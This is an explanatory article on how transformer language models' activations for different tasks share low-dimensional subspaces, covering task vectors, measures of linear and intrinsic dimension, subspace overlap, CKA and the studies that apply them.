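# Shared low-dimensional activation subspaces in transformer language models, and what they show about generalisation across tasks

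## Activations, tasks and the question of shared directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. One network, with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can translate French, multiply, recall capital cities and judge whether an argument is valid. As it runs, it produces activations, which are numbers that hold its intermediate results and differ from one input to the next. Much of the variation in these activations can fall along a few directions, and some of those directions can be common to many tasks. These common directions form a shared low-dimensional subspace. Researchers disagree about what these subspaces are, including whether they explain why ability or behaviour carries over from one task to another.

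### From tokens to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector for "it" can gain information about the noun that "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons, processes each position separately.

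Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it. If h is the vector at some position before a layer, the vector after that layer is

h′ = h + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + m

where a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its perceptron. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position along the way.

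An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the d numbers, whatever their overall size. A subspace consists of all the vectors made by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in that set. Directions matter more here than single coordinates because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

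### A distributed code can occupy few dimensions

The simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each thing its own neuron. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted this local scheme with a distributed one, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many things. A code spread over many neurons can still fill only a few dimensions, and a case with three neurons shows why.

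Suppose a network uses three neurons to represent how favourable a film review is (s) and how formal it is (t). The neurons' activities are 2s + t, s + 2t and s − t. Every neuron responds to both properties, so the code is distributed, and no single neuron stands for favourability or formality. But the third neuron's activity always equals the first's minus the second's, so on a plot with one axis per neuron, all possible reviews lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Two directions are enough to describe every point on the plane, because each point is s times (2, 1, 1) plus t times (1, 2, −1).

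Neuroscientists had this picture before it spread to language models. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) drew a very similar three-neuron sketch in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*. They studied whether the planes for different tasks point the same way in monkeys' motor cortex, as others now do for transformers. In their recordings, the planes largely did. Activations with thousands of coordinates never fit a plane exactly, so "low-dimensional" means that a few directions capture most of the variation, by a threshold that the researcher chooses. The activations may also lie on a curved surface, which makes it harder to count their dimensions.

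### Tasks, transfer and three ways of looking inside

A task is a rule that links inputs to correct outputs, such as countries to their capitals. Experimenters can present a task only through particular prompts, whose wording, layout and answer labels also affect the activations. Transfer occurs when training or context from one task improves performance or changes behaviour on another. In in-context learning, a model performs a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow".

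Researchers often study activations by training a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts some property of the input from the activation alone. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the property, but not that the network represents the property separately. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a network with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although nothing in the network represents red as such.

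In two further methods, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. For a single direction q of length one, ablation replaces the activation h with h − (q·h)q, where q·h measures how far h extends along q. If performance on a task drops, the model may have depended on the removed part. Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one input into the same place in a run on another. If the output changes to suit the first input, the copied part carried the information that caused the change.

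### Task vectors

The first evidence that a model might represent a task as a single vector came from patching. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models a prompt with several examples of a task, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum" and an arrow. They recorded the activation at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query and an arrow, without examples, and patched the recorded vector in at the same layer. Over 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and finding the next letter of the alphabet, this kept 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without examples or the patch, the models reached only 10–20%.

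In a second test, the experimenters showed the model examples of one task, such as "next letter", while injecting the vector of another, such as "convert to upper case". In the three pairings they tried, the model performed the injected task with 77% to 95% accuracy. So the vector largely overrode the examples, though the study only included tasks with one-token answers.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result at the same time with a different method. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for a task, then inserted that average into runs on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed any rule. Some heads restored the correct answer much better than others. They summed the average outputs of the best heads (ten in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J) and called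 the result a function vector. Adding a task's function vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for the antonym task also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the prompts it came from.

Todd and colleagues chose the heads by their average effect across all tasks, so they used the same heads for every task, but the vector those heads produced differed from task to task. Shared components can therefore carry task-specific content.

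Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trace the term "task vector" to work by Gabriel Ilharco and others in 2022, where it meant a direction in the space of a model's weights. Here it always means a direction in activation space that encodes which task the prompt calls for. Later work has complicated the 2023 account. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that task information was often weak or spread over several places. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example blended from those in the prompt, and they confirmed that it fails on mappings too complex for one example to convey. Researchers still disagree about which activations count as task vectors, according to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference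 in Transformers* (2026).

A task vector also differs from a shared subspace. The vector gives the overall position of a task's activations, while the shared subspace most studies look for describes how activations vary around that position as the inputs change. Two tasks' activations can be far apart but vary in the same directions, or be close together but vary in different ones.

### Three meanings of "convergence"

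Writers use "convergence" for at least three findings about activations, and evidence for one often turns up in arguments about another.

The main subject here is convergence between tasks: within a single trained model, activations from different tasks vary along the same directions.

The word can also describe activations settling into few directions during training, or from one layer to the next. The best-known early case is neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer activations for each class bunch together around that class's average late in training (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that activations in language models collapse rapidly, then expand, then concentrate again. None of this requires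 tasks to share directions, since a model could compress the activations for every task strongly and use different directions for each.

Separately trained models may develop similar geometry. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between image models and text models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent trend was an artefact of how similarity scores rise with model size, although models still agree on which inputs are near neighbours. Two models have separate activation spaces, so their directions can't be compared without a mapping between the spaces. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence about whether translation and arithmetic share directions inside either one.

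### Four views of shared directions

There are four main accounts of why tasks within one model appear to share directions. The first is that the model's decisions depend on the same small subspace whatever the task. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the steps in which a model generates its answer. The second is that the directions represent concepts, so tasks overlap to the extent that they draw on the same ones. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar idea, a persistent "conceptual subspace". The third is that each task has its own small subspace, which the model needs for that task and little else. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) argues this for logical inference. The fourth is that the sharing reflects the input text or the measuring method,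 and would appear even if the model used a separate mechanism for each task.

The views differ most clearly in their predictions about ablation. Removing mechanisms that tasks share should impair many tasks at once, whereas removing a subspace specific to one task should impair only that task. The views could all be partly right, at different layers or for different groups of tasks.

### Why overlap does not entail transfer

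The idea that overlap produces transfer goes back at least to the 1986 chapter. Hinton and colleagues imagined a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections leading out of the active neurons, so the network automatically generalises to similar patterns of activity, such as the one for gorillas. If the two patterns were orthogonal (at right angles), learning the new fact would not change the network's response to gorillas.

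When two activations lie in the same subspace, training on one can improve the output for the other, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a later part of the network computes its output by multiplying an activation x by weights w. When training corrects an error on x, it adds a multiple of x to the weights, so w becomes w + cx. The output for another activation y then shifts by c(x·y). The inner product x·y can be positive, negative or zero even when x and y share a subspace. In the three-neuron example, (2, 1, 1) and (0, −3, 3) lie on the same plane, but their inner product is zero, so correcting the output for one doesn't change the output for the other. The inner product of (2, 1, 1) and (−2, −1, −1) is negative, so correcting the output for one shifts the output for the other in the opposite direction.

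The model may also not use the shared directions. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the residual stream stays there until some layer cancels it, so activations can vary strongly along a direction in every task even if no later layer depends on it. Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) distinguishes the weak claim that a few dimensions conveniently summarise the data from the strong claim that the circuit operates in those dimensions, and shows that ordinary analysis choices can make either look true.

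The activation subspaces of two tasks can overlap even if the tasks share no skill. A chemistry test and a grammar test, if both are multiple choice, will both produce variation along the directions that encode the letters A to D. Networks also represent more features in their activations than they have neurons, which Olah calls superposition. He distinguishes this from composition, where independent features such as colour and shape combine freely. Composition allows generalisation to new cases, but features in superposition may overlap only because the network has too few dimensions to keep them separate, and then they are more likely to interfere with each other.

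Most studies measure overlap in a finished model that has already trained on text resembling all the tasks, so the overlap could be a result of that training rather than the means by which learning one task improved performance on another. A stronger test would measure the overlap first, train the model on one task, and check whether the tasks that overlap more with it improve more, and whether those gains shrink when the experimenter blocks the shared directions.

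## How dimension and overlap are measured

To find out whether tasks share directions, researchers have to measure how many directions each task's activations vary in and how much those directions overlap between tasks. There are several measures of each, and their results can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same activations.

All of these measures start from a table of activations. The researcher runs the model on n inputs for a task, records the activation at one layer and one token position (usually the last token) for each input, and stacks the vectors as rows. The researcher then centres the data by subtracting each column's average, which removes the task's average activation and leaves the variation around it. If the researcher pools two tasks before centring, the difference between their averages stays in the data and counts as a direction of variation.

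### Linear dimension

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the centred activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/(n − 1), where X is the centred table. Each direction's eigenvalue λ is the variance along it.

In the film-review example, the three neurons' activities are 2s + t, s + 2t and s − t, where s is favourability and t is formality. If s and t vary independently with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 9, 3 and 0. Position along the first component depends on s + t, and position along the second on s − t. The analysis therefore recovers the right plane, but each of its axes mixes favourability and formality.

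In real activations few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the researcher needs a rule for discounting small ones. Three are common:

- A variance threshold counts how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, often 90%.
- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².
- Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total. Some authors use the square roots of the eigenvalues instead, which gives a higher number.

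For the film reviews, these three measures give 2, 1.6 and about 1.75. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and effective rank are both D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count, because one extra tiny eigenvalue hardly changes it but raises the strict rank by one. The paper also cites a finding that when the ratio is D, the D directions with the most variance typically hold 70–80% of the total, leaving 20–30% in the other directions.

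A single strong direction can make these measures differ widely. Suppose one of 100 eigenvalues equals 100 and the other 99 each equal 1.

| Measure | All 100 directions | Without the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Directions holding 50% of the variance | 1 | 50 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 19.7 | 99 |
| Directions holding 90% of the variance | 81 | 90 |
| Strict rank | 100 | 99 |

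Suppose the covariance matrix of the activations has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. The participation ratio is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9, because squaring gives the largest eigenvalue most of the weight. But the top four directions hold only 52% of the variance, and the other 96 share the rest equally. The ratio can be misleading in the same way for many language models, because a few of their activation coordinates are far larger than the others. Researchers can guard against this by plotting all the eigenvalues, or by reporting the result with and without the top direction.

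A low linear dimension means that most of the variance in the activations lies in a few directions. The low-variance directions can still affect the model's output, because a later layer can multiply a small signal by large weights.

### Small samples look low-dimensional

Two points always lie on a line, and three on a plane. After centring, n activation vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions, because the centred vectors add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others. With 200 prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations, a researcher can find at most 199 dimensions, even if the activations spread evenly through all 4,096.

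The participation ratio comes out too low well before it reaches this limit. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule for large samples in which the activation vectors have similar lengths:

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons) + 1/(true ratio)

The neuron term matters for brain recordings, which cover only a sample of the cells. In a language model the researcher can record every neuron, so only the number of inputs biases the measurement. Suppose translation and logic both have a true participation ratio of 200, but the researcher has 2,000 translation prompts and 150 logic prompts. The measured values would be about 182 and 86, and logic would look like a much simpler task than translation.

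The bias arises because the standard calculation multiplies some inputs' activations by themselves. Chun and colleagues corrected it by averaging only over products of distinct inputs. They tested the correction on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard estimate was far too low, although it still rose and fell across the layers roughly as it should. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they varied the number of sentences.

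Noise raises the participation ratio, making activations look higher-dimensional than they are. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses a case in which each data point is a token's activation averaged over many contexts. The error in each average adds about the same variance in every direction. The variance behind this error differed 700-fold between training runs with different random seeds, so it could easily create a false difference in measured dimension between models. Splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between the halves reduces this bias, because independent errors tend to cancel.

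### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in a set, even if the set is curved. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because the angle θ alone locates any point (cos θ, sin θ) on it. Its linear dimension is 2, because no straight line contains it. For points spread evenly around the circle, the variance is ½ along each axis, so the participation ratio, effective rank and 90% threshold all give 2.

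Linear dimension can be much larger than intrinsic dimension. The curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ) has 100 equal covariance eigenvalues, so its linear dimension is 100, yet one angle still locates every point on it. Intrinsic dimension is therefore suited to counting the properties that vary independently. Questions about ablation call for linear dimension, because ablation removes straight directions. To erase the angle from a circle completely, for example, an experimenter has to remove both dimensions of the plane it lies in. Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models tend to be small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reported values of 1–3% of the available dimensions for six small models.

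The most widely used estimator is TwoNN (short for "two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It needs only two distances for each point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. Assume that the points scatter independently, with constant density out to the second neighbour. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of radius r₂. In m dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power m, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x of the point is (1/x)ᵐ. Writing μ for the ratio r₂/r₁ gives

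P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵐ, or −ln P(μ > x) = m ln x

This law does not depend on the density of the points, which is the method's main attraction. Facco and colleagues derive the same law by comparing the volumes of successive shells around a point. To estimate m, the researcher computes μ for every point and finds, for each value, the fraction of points with a larger μ. Plotting minus the logarithm of that fraction against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate of m.

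On a one-dimensional curve, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, but in ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does. Facco and colleagues used the ratio of these two distances to estimate the dimension of 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and got 2.01.

### Where TwoNN goes wrong

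Real data break these assumptions. Outliers produce very large ratios that tilt the fitted line. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05 using all the points and 22.16 after discarding the 10% with the largest ratios, and they made this trimming part of the method. Sharp edges in the data, where the density drops suddenly, make the estimate too high.

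Noise also makes the estimate too high, by an amount that depends on the sample size. Facco and colleagues scattered points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. As they added points, the distances between neighbours shrank to the size of the noise, and the estimate climbed. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate is stable. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, developed an alternative called Gride, which compares distances to farther neighbours instead of discarding data. Few studies check these assumptions as carefully as Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) did for protein and image transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They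 reported estimates from a quarter of their data, within a range of sample sizes where the estimate changed little. They also confirmed that density was roughly constant across each point's first six neighbours, on average.

In high dimensions, TwoNN instead underestimates the dimension. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) found this error on synthetic data whose true dimension is known. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that the shortfall grows steeply as the true dimension rises. Estimation is difficult partly because the ratios bunch together, with half of them below 1.007 in 100 dimensions.

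Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the estimates don't track intrinsic dimension even in relative terms. A network layer can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Functions with this limit can lower the dimension of a surface but can't raise it, so intrinsic dimension should never rise from one layer to the next. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, estimates from 10,000 prompts rose through the early layers.

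This argument shows that the estimates can't be taken literally, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Strict intrinsic dimension is a property of infinitely small neighbourhoods. Schulte and Rügamer point out that it is zero for any language model, because finite strings of tokens give only isolated points. TwoNN instead estimates dimension at the scale of the spacing between sample points. At that scale a thin ribbon can look one-dimensional, and a layer that stretches its width a thousandfold can make it look two-dimensional, although its strict dimension is 2 throughout. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, whose exponential is the effective rank, so in practice TwoNN may measure much the same thing as the linear measures.

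The choice of inputs can reverse a comparison of estimated dimensions. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took activations from Qwen3-8B at the last word of each text. Nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

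The explanation is that activations for the same word cluster together. If each word appears in more than k texts, where k is the number of neighbours the estimator uses, an activation's neighbours are mostly the same word in other contexts, and the estimate describes how context changes one word. If each word appears in fewer texts, the neighbours include other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. For N texts, the changeover begins at N/k distinct words, which Osman and colleagues confirmed in eight models. They used Gride and a related estimator rather than TwoNN, but the same reasoning applies to any method based on neighbours. Tasks often differ in how many distinct words their prompts end with, and this alone may explain a difference in their estimated dimensions.

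### Angles between subspaces

Two tasks can have the same linear and intrinsic dimension without sharing any directions, as with two circles in completely orthogonal planes. To measure overlap, researchers usually keep the top k principal components for each task and compute the principal angles between the two subspaces they span.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until there are k angles. For example, a floor and a wall meet along a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. If the columns of U and V are the two tasks' components, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

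Projection overlap reduces the angles to one number, the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k

The overlap between two subspaces is the share of its squared length that a vector from one keeps, on average, when projected onto the other. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. For a floor and an adjoining wall it is 0.5, because the two planes share the direction of the line where they meet and their other directions are perpendicular.

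The average overlap doesn't show whether two subspaces share any directions. An overlap of 0.1 between two 50-dimensional subspaces could mean that they share five directions exactly and are otherwise at right angles, or that all 50 principal angles are about 72° and they share no direction. Only in the first case is there a shared subspace to ablate, so a study should report the individual angles.

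Projection overlap also gives every component equal weight, including weak ones that may be mostly noise. An alternative is to compute what fraction of one task's variance falls inside the other task's subspace, but the dominant direction can again distort the result. With the 100 eigenvalues from the table above, a subspace containing only the strongest direction captures half the variance and misses the other 99 directions.

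### How much overlap to expect by chance

Random subspaces also overlap. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in a d-dimensional space add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each is 1/d on average. Projecting the vector onto a k-dimensional subspace keeps k of these squared coordinates, or on average k/d of the squared length. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space therefore have an expected overlap of 50/4,096, or about 0.012.

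An overlap of 0.25 is well above that baseline, but it can occur even if the two tasks have no special relationship. Suppose most of the variance in the model's activations lies in the same 200 directions for text of any kind. The top components for both tasks will then come from those directions, and two subspaces chosen at random among them have an expected overlap of 50/200, or 0.25. The tasks share these 200 directions with everything else the model processes.

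The closest pair of directions is even more misleading than the average. The smallest principal angle between the two random subspaces is roughly 77° in the full space but only about 30° within the 200 directions, according to random-matrix theory. A researcher who searched for the best-aligned pair could mistake this chance alignment for a shared feature.

A fairer baseline uses random subspaces drawn from the directions the model's activations occupy on ordinary text, or the overlap with unrelated tasks in the same prompt format. Researchers can also estimate an upper reference point by splitting one task's prompts into two halves and comparing the resulting subspaces. If the halves overlap by only 0.6, sampling error alone accounts for the missing 0.4, and an overlap of 0.55 between two different tasks is close to the highest that could be measured with that data.

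### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. For every pair of inputs, the researcher takes the inner product of their centred activations, which gives an n × n table of similarities. The researcher then makes the same table from the other set of activations. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector. In terms of the centred activations X and Y, it is

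CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Rotating a set of activations doesn't change its inner products, so CKA doesn't depend on which directions the activations use. This makes it suitable for comparing separately trained models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same design from different random starts, then tried to match each layer with its counterpart in another network. CKA gave the correct match 99.3% of the time. Measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique that doesn't account for how strong each direction is, were correct at most 15.1% of the time.

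The same property is a serious limitation when researchers compare tasks within one model. Two sets of activations can have a CKA of 1 even if they lie in subspaces at right angles, so a high score is not evidence of shared directions. CKA also requires each input in one set to be paired with an input in the other. A researcher can compare the same words under an instruction to translate and an instruction to give the antonym, but French sentences and arithmetic problems have no natural pairing.

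Strong directions dominate CKA as well. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA weights each match between components by the product of their eigenvalues. Suppose two sets of activations both have the eigenvalues in the table above, and arrange the inputs identically along the strongest direction but in completely unrelated ways along the other 99. Their CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99.

The centered kernel alignment (CKA) score is also above zero for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score for random activations. When both sets have P dimensions and there are N inputs, the approximation reduces to P/(P + N + 1). For 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.89 with 500 inputs and 0.04 with about 100,000. The bias should be smaller for real activations, because *Estimating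 Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that it grows with intrinsic dimension, but it can still be large. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled brain responses so that they no longer matched the images shown, the standard CKA score hardly changed, while a debiased version correctly gave zero.

Shuffling also provides a baseline for any similarity score that depends on matched inputs. Gröger and colleagues recompute the score many times with the inputs' pairing scrambled, and count only the amount by which the real score exceeds a high percentile of the scrambled scores. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, each scrambled run must also take the best match, because the highest of many chance scores is well above the average. Comparing two 32-layer models, for instance, involves 1,024 pairs. A score above this baseline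 shows that the two sets of activations have something in common, but what they share could be as simple as information about prompt length.

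## How many dimensions language models use, and whether fewer means better generalisation

Language models' activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but most estimates of their intrinsic dimension fall between 5 and 40. The estimates rise and fall across layers and during training. The evidence is about evenly split on the popular interpretation that a falling dimension shows the network discarding irrelevant detail and keeping what generalises.

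### Early results from proteins and images

Valeriani and colleagues measured the dimension at every layer of transformers for protein sequences and images. They averaged each protein's activations over all positions and applied the TwoNN estimator. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimate climbed to about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again near the output. The image models also peaked early, but their estimates then fell only to about 22.

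The activations were most informative after the peak, where the dimension was low. Valeriani and colleagues measured this by checking how often a protein's nearest neighbours belonged to its superfamily, a group of distantly related proteins. During training, the peak formed first, and information about protein families emerged as the later layers compressed. These results suggested that networks form useful abstractions by reducing dimension.

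### A high-dimensional phase in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found nearly the opposite for text. They studied five models of about 7 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. They gave the models 20-word passages from novels, Wikipedia and a large mixed corpus called the Pile, and recorded the activation at the last token. They then estimated its dimension with Gride, which uses more distant neighbours than TwoNN. The estimate peaked in the intermediate layers of every model, at roughly layers 7 to 20 in four of them and layers 17 to 23 in OPT.

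The peak seems to depend on what the models have learned about language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus and drew passages from the result, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and Pythia's peak grew during training.

The shuffling control also rules out differences in the passages' final words as an explanation. Osman and colleagues showed that the number of distinct final words in a sample can change the estimate, but shuffling preserves word frequencies, so both sets of passages end in a similar mix of words. One weakness is that Cheng and colleagues chose the number of neighbours separately for each condition, and it differed between ordinary and shuffled text in 12 of 15 comparisons. This probably doesn't explain the result, because they used the same number in both conditions for OPT and Pythia on the novels, and the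 peak for ordinary text was still well above the one for shuffled text.

To find out what information the peak layers contain, Cheng and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict properties of a sentence from its activation. Predictions of surface properties, such as the sentence's length or which words it contained, got worse as the dimension rose. They trained other networks to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, two clauses had been reversed, or a noun or verb had been replaced with a random word. These networks generally came close to their best accuracy within the peak and kept it in later layers.

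Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments followed the same pattern. This is transfer only in a limited sense, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the new task and the texts resembled the language models' training data.

Models with an earlier peak also predicted the next word better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, the rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and the model's prediction error was 0.65. Higher peaks also went with lower error, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could easily be chance. The 15 points come from only five models, and three are from OPT, whose peak is unusually late, so even the stronger correlation may not hold for other models.

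### What the estimates measure

Mabrok used TwoNN to estimate peak dimensions of 19.2 to 22.1 in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The peak hardly depended on the number of coordinates in the activations, which ranged from 768 to 2,048. A maximum-likelihood estimator, which uses more neighbours per point, gave peaks of 23 to 30 for the same models. The agreement across models may be partly an artefact, because Mabrok used only about 1,800 activations per layer and TwoNN underestimates higher dimensions by more, which would make the estimates look more alike. Cheng and colleagues used larger samples and found that the peak grew with model size in Pythia.

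An estimate of dimension can describe either how context changes a single word's activations or how activations differ between words, depending on how many passages end in the same word. Ordinary samples mix the two, because in 10,000 passages cut off at arbitrary words, several hundred will end in "the", while many other words will appear at the end only once.

Osman and colleagues found a mid-layer peak in both kinds of estimate, so the choice of sample probably didn't cause it. They also found a second, sharper peak in the late layers, but only in samples at the changeover between the two kinds of estimate, and they attribute it to that changeover. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of an activation's close neighbours ended in the same word. By the final layers this share had fallen to between 20% and 40% in the most varied samples, so the estimate had begun to depend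 on comparisons between different words. All five of Cheng and colleagues' models also had a second peak near the output, which was as high as the first in OLMo and lower in the others. This peak may have the same cause.

The mid-layer peak can't be a literal count of coordinates, because Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. They found that the estimates rose because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia. Suppose an activation's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11 in one layer and 20 and 21 in the next. The ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, which roughly doubles the estimated dimension. A layer that added independent variation in many directions would have this effect, because it would add about the same amount to every squared distance. The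 peak is better understood as a stage where the variance is spread over many directions.

### In-context learning and fine-tuning

A model can improve at a task through examples in its prompt or through fine-tuning (further training that changes its weights). Two studies compared how the two methods affect dimension and reached opposite conclusions.

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) measured the dimension of activations on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In Llama-3-8B, the dimension peaked near layer 16, at 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) tested four models on eight datasets, including MMLU. Prompts with five or more examples consistently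 gave a higher dimension than fine-tuning, which left the dimension close to its value without examples.

| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompt examples | A pool of five per subject | Random draws from 1,000 |
| Estimator | Gride, 16th and 32nd neighbours | TwoNN, 1st and 2nd neighbours |
| Extent of fine-tuning | Until accuracy was close to that with five examples | Four passes through 1,000 examples |
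| Higher dimension | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |

Any of these differences could account for the disagreement. Janapati and Ji gave each question its own random selection of examples, which made their prompts more varied and could have raised the dimension. Doimo and colleagues had so few examples to choose from that questions on one subject probably shared the same five. This may also help explain why, with five examples, their early-layer activations formed clusters that closely matched the subjects. The length of fine-tuning matters too, since Janapati and Ji found that in longer runs the dimension sometimes dropped at first but generally rose later.

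Janapati and Ji's results don't show a consistent relationship between dimension and accuracy. Fine-tuning gave a lower dimension than prompting with examples, and the highest average accuracy on all eight datasets. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 68%, against 43% for prompts with ten examples. But when they added examples to the prompt, the dimension rose until there were about five or ten, then levelled off or fell. In five of six such experiments, the number of examples with the highest dimension also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy.

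### Dimension falls as the model settles on an answer

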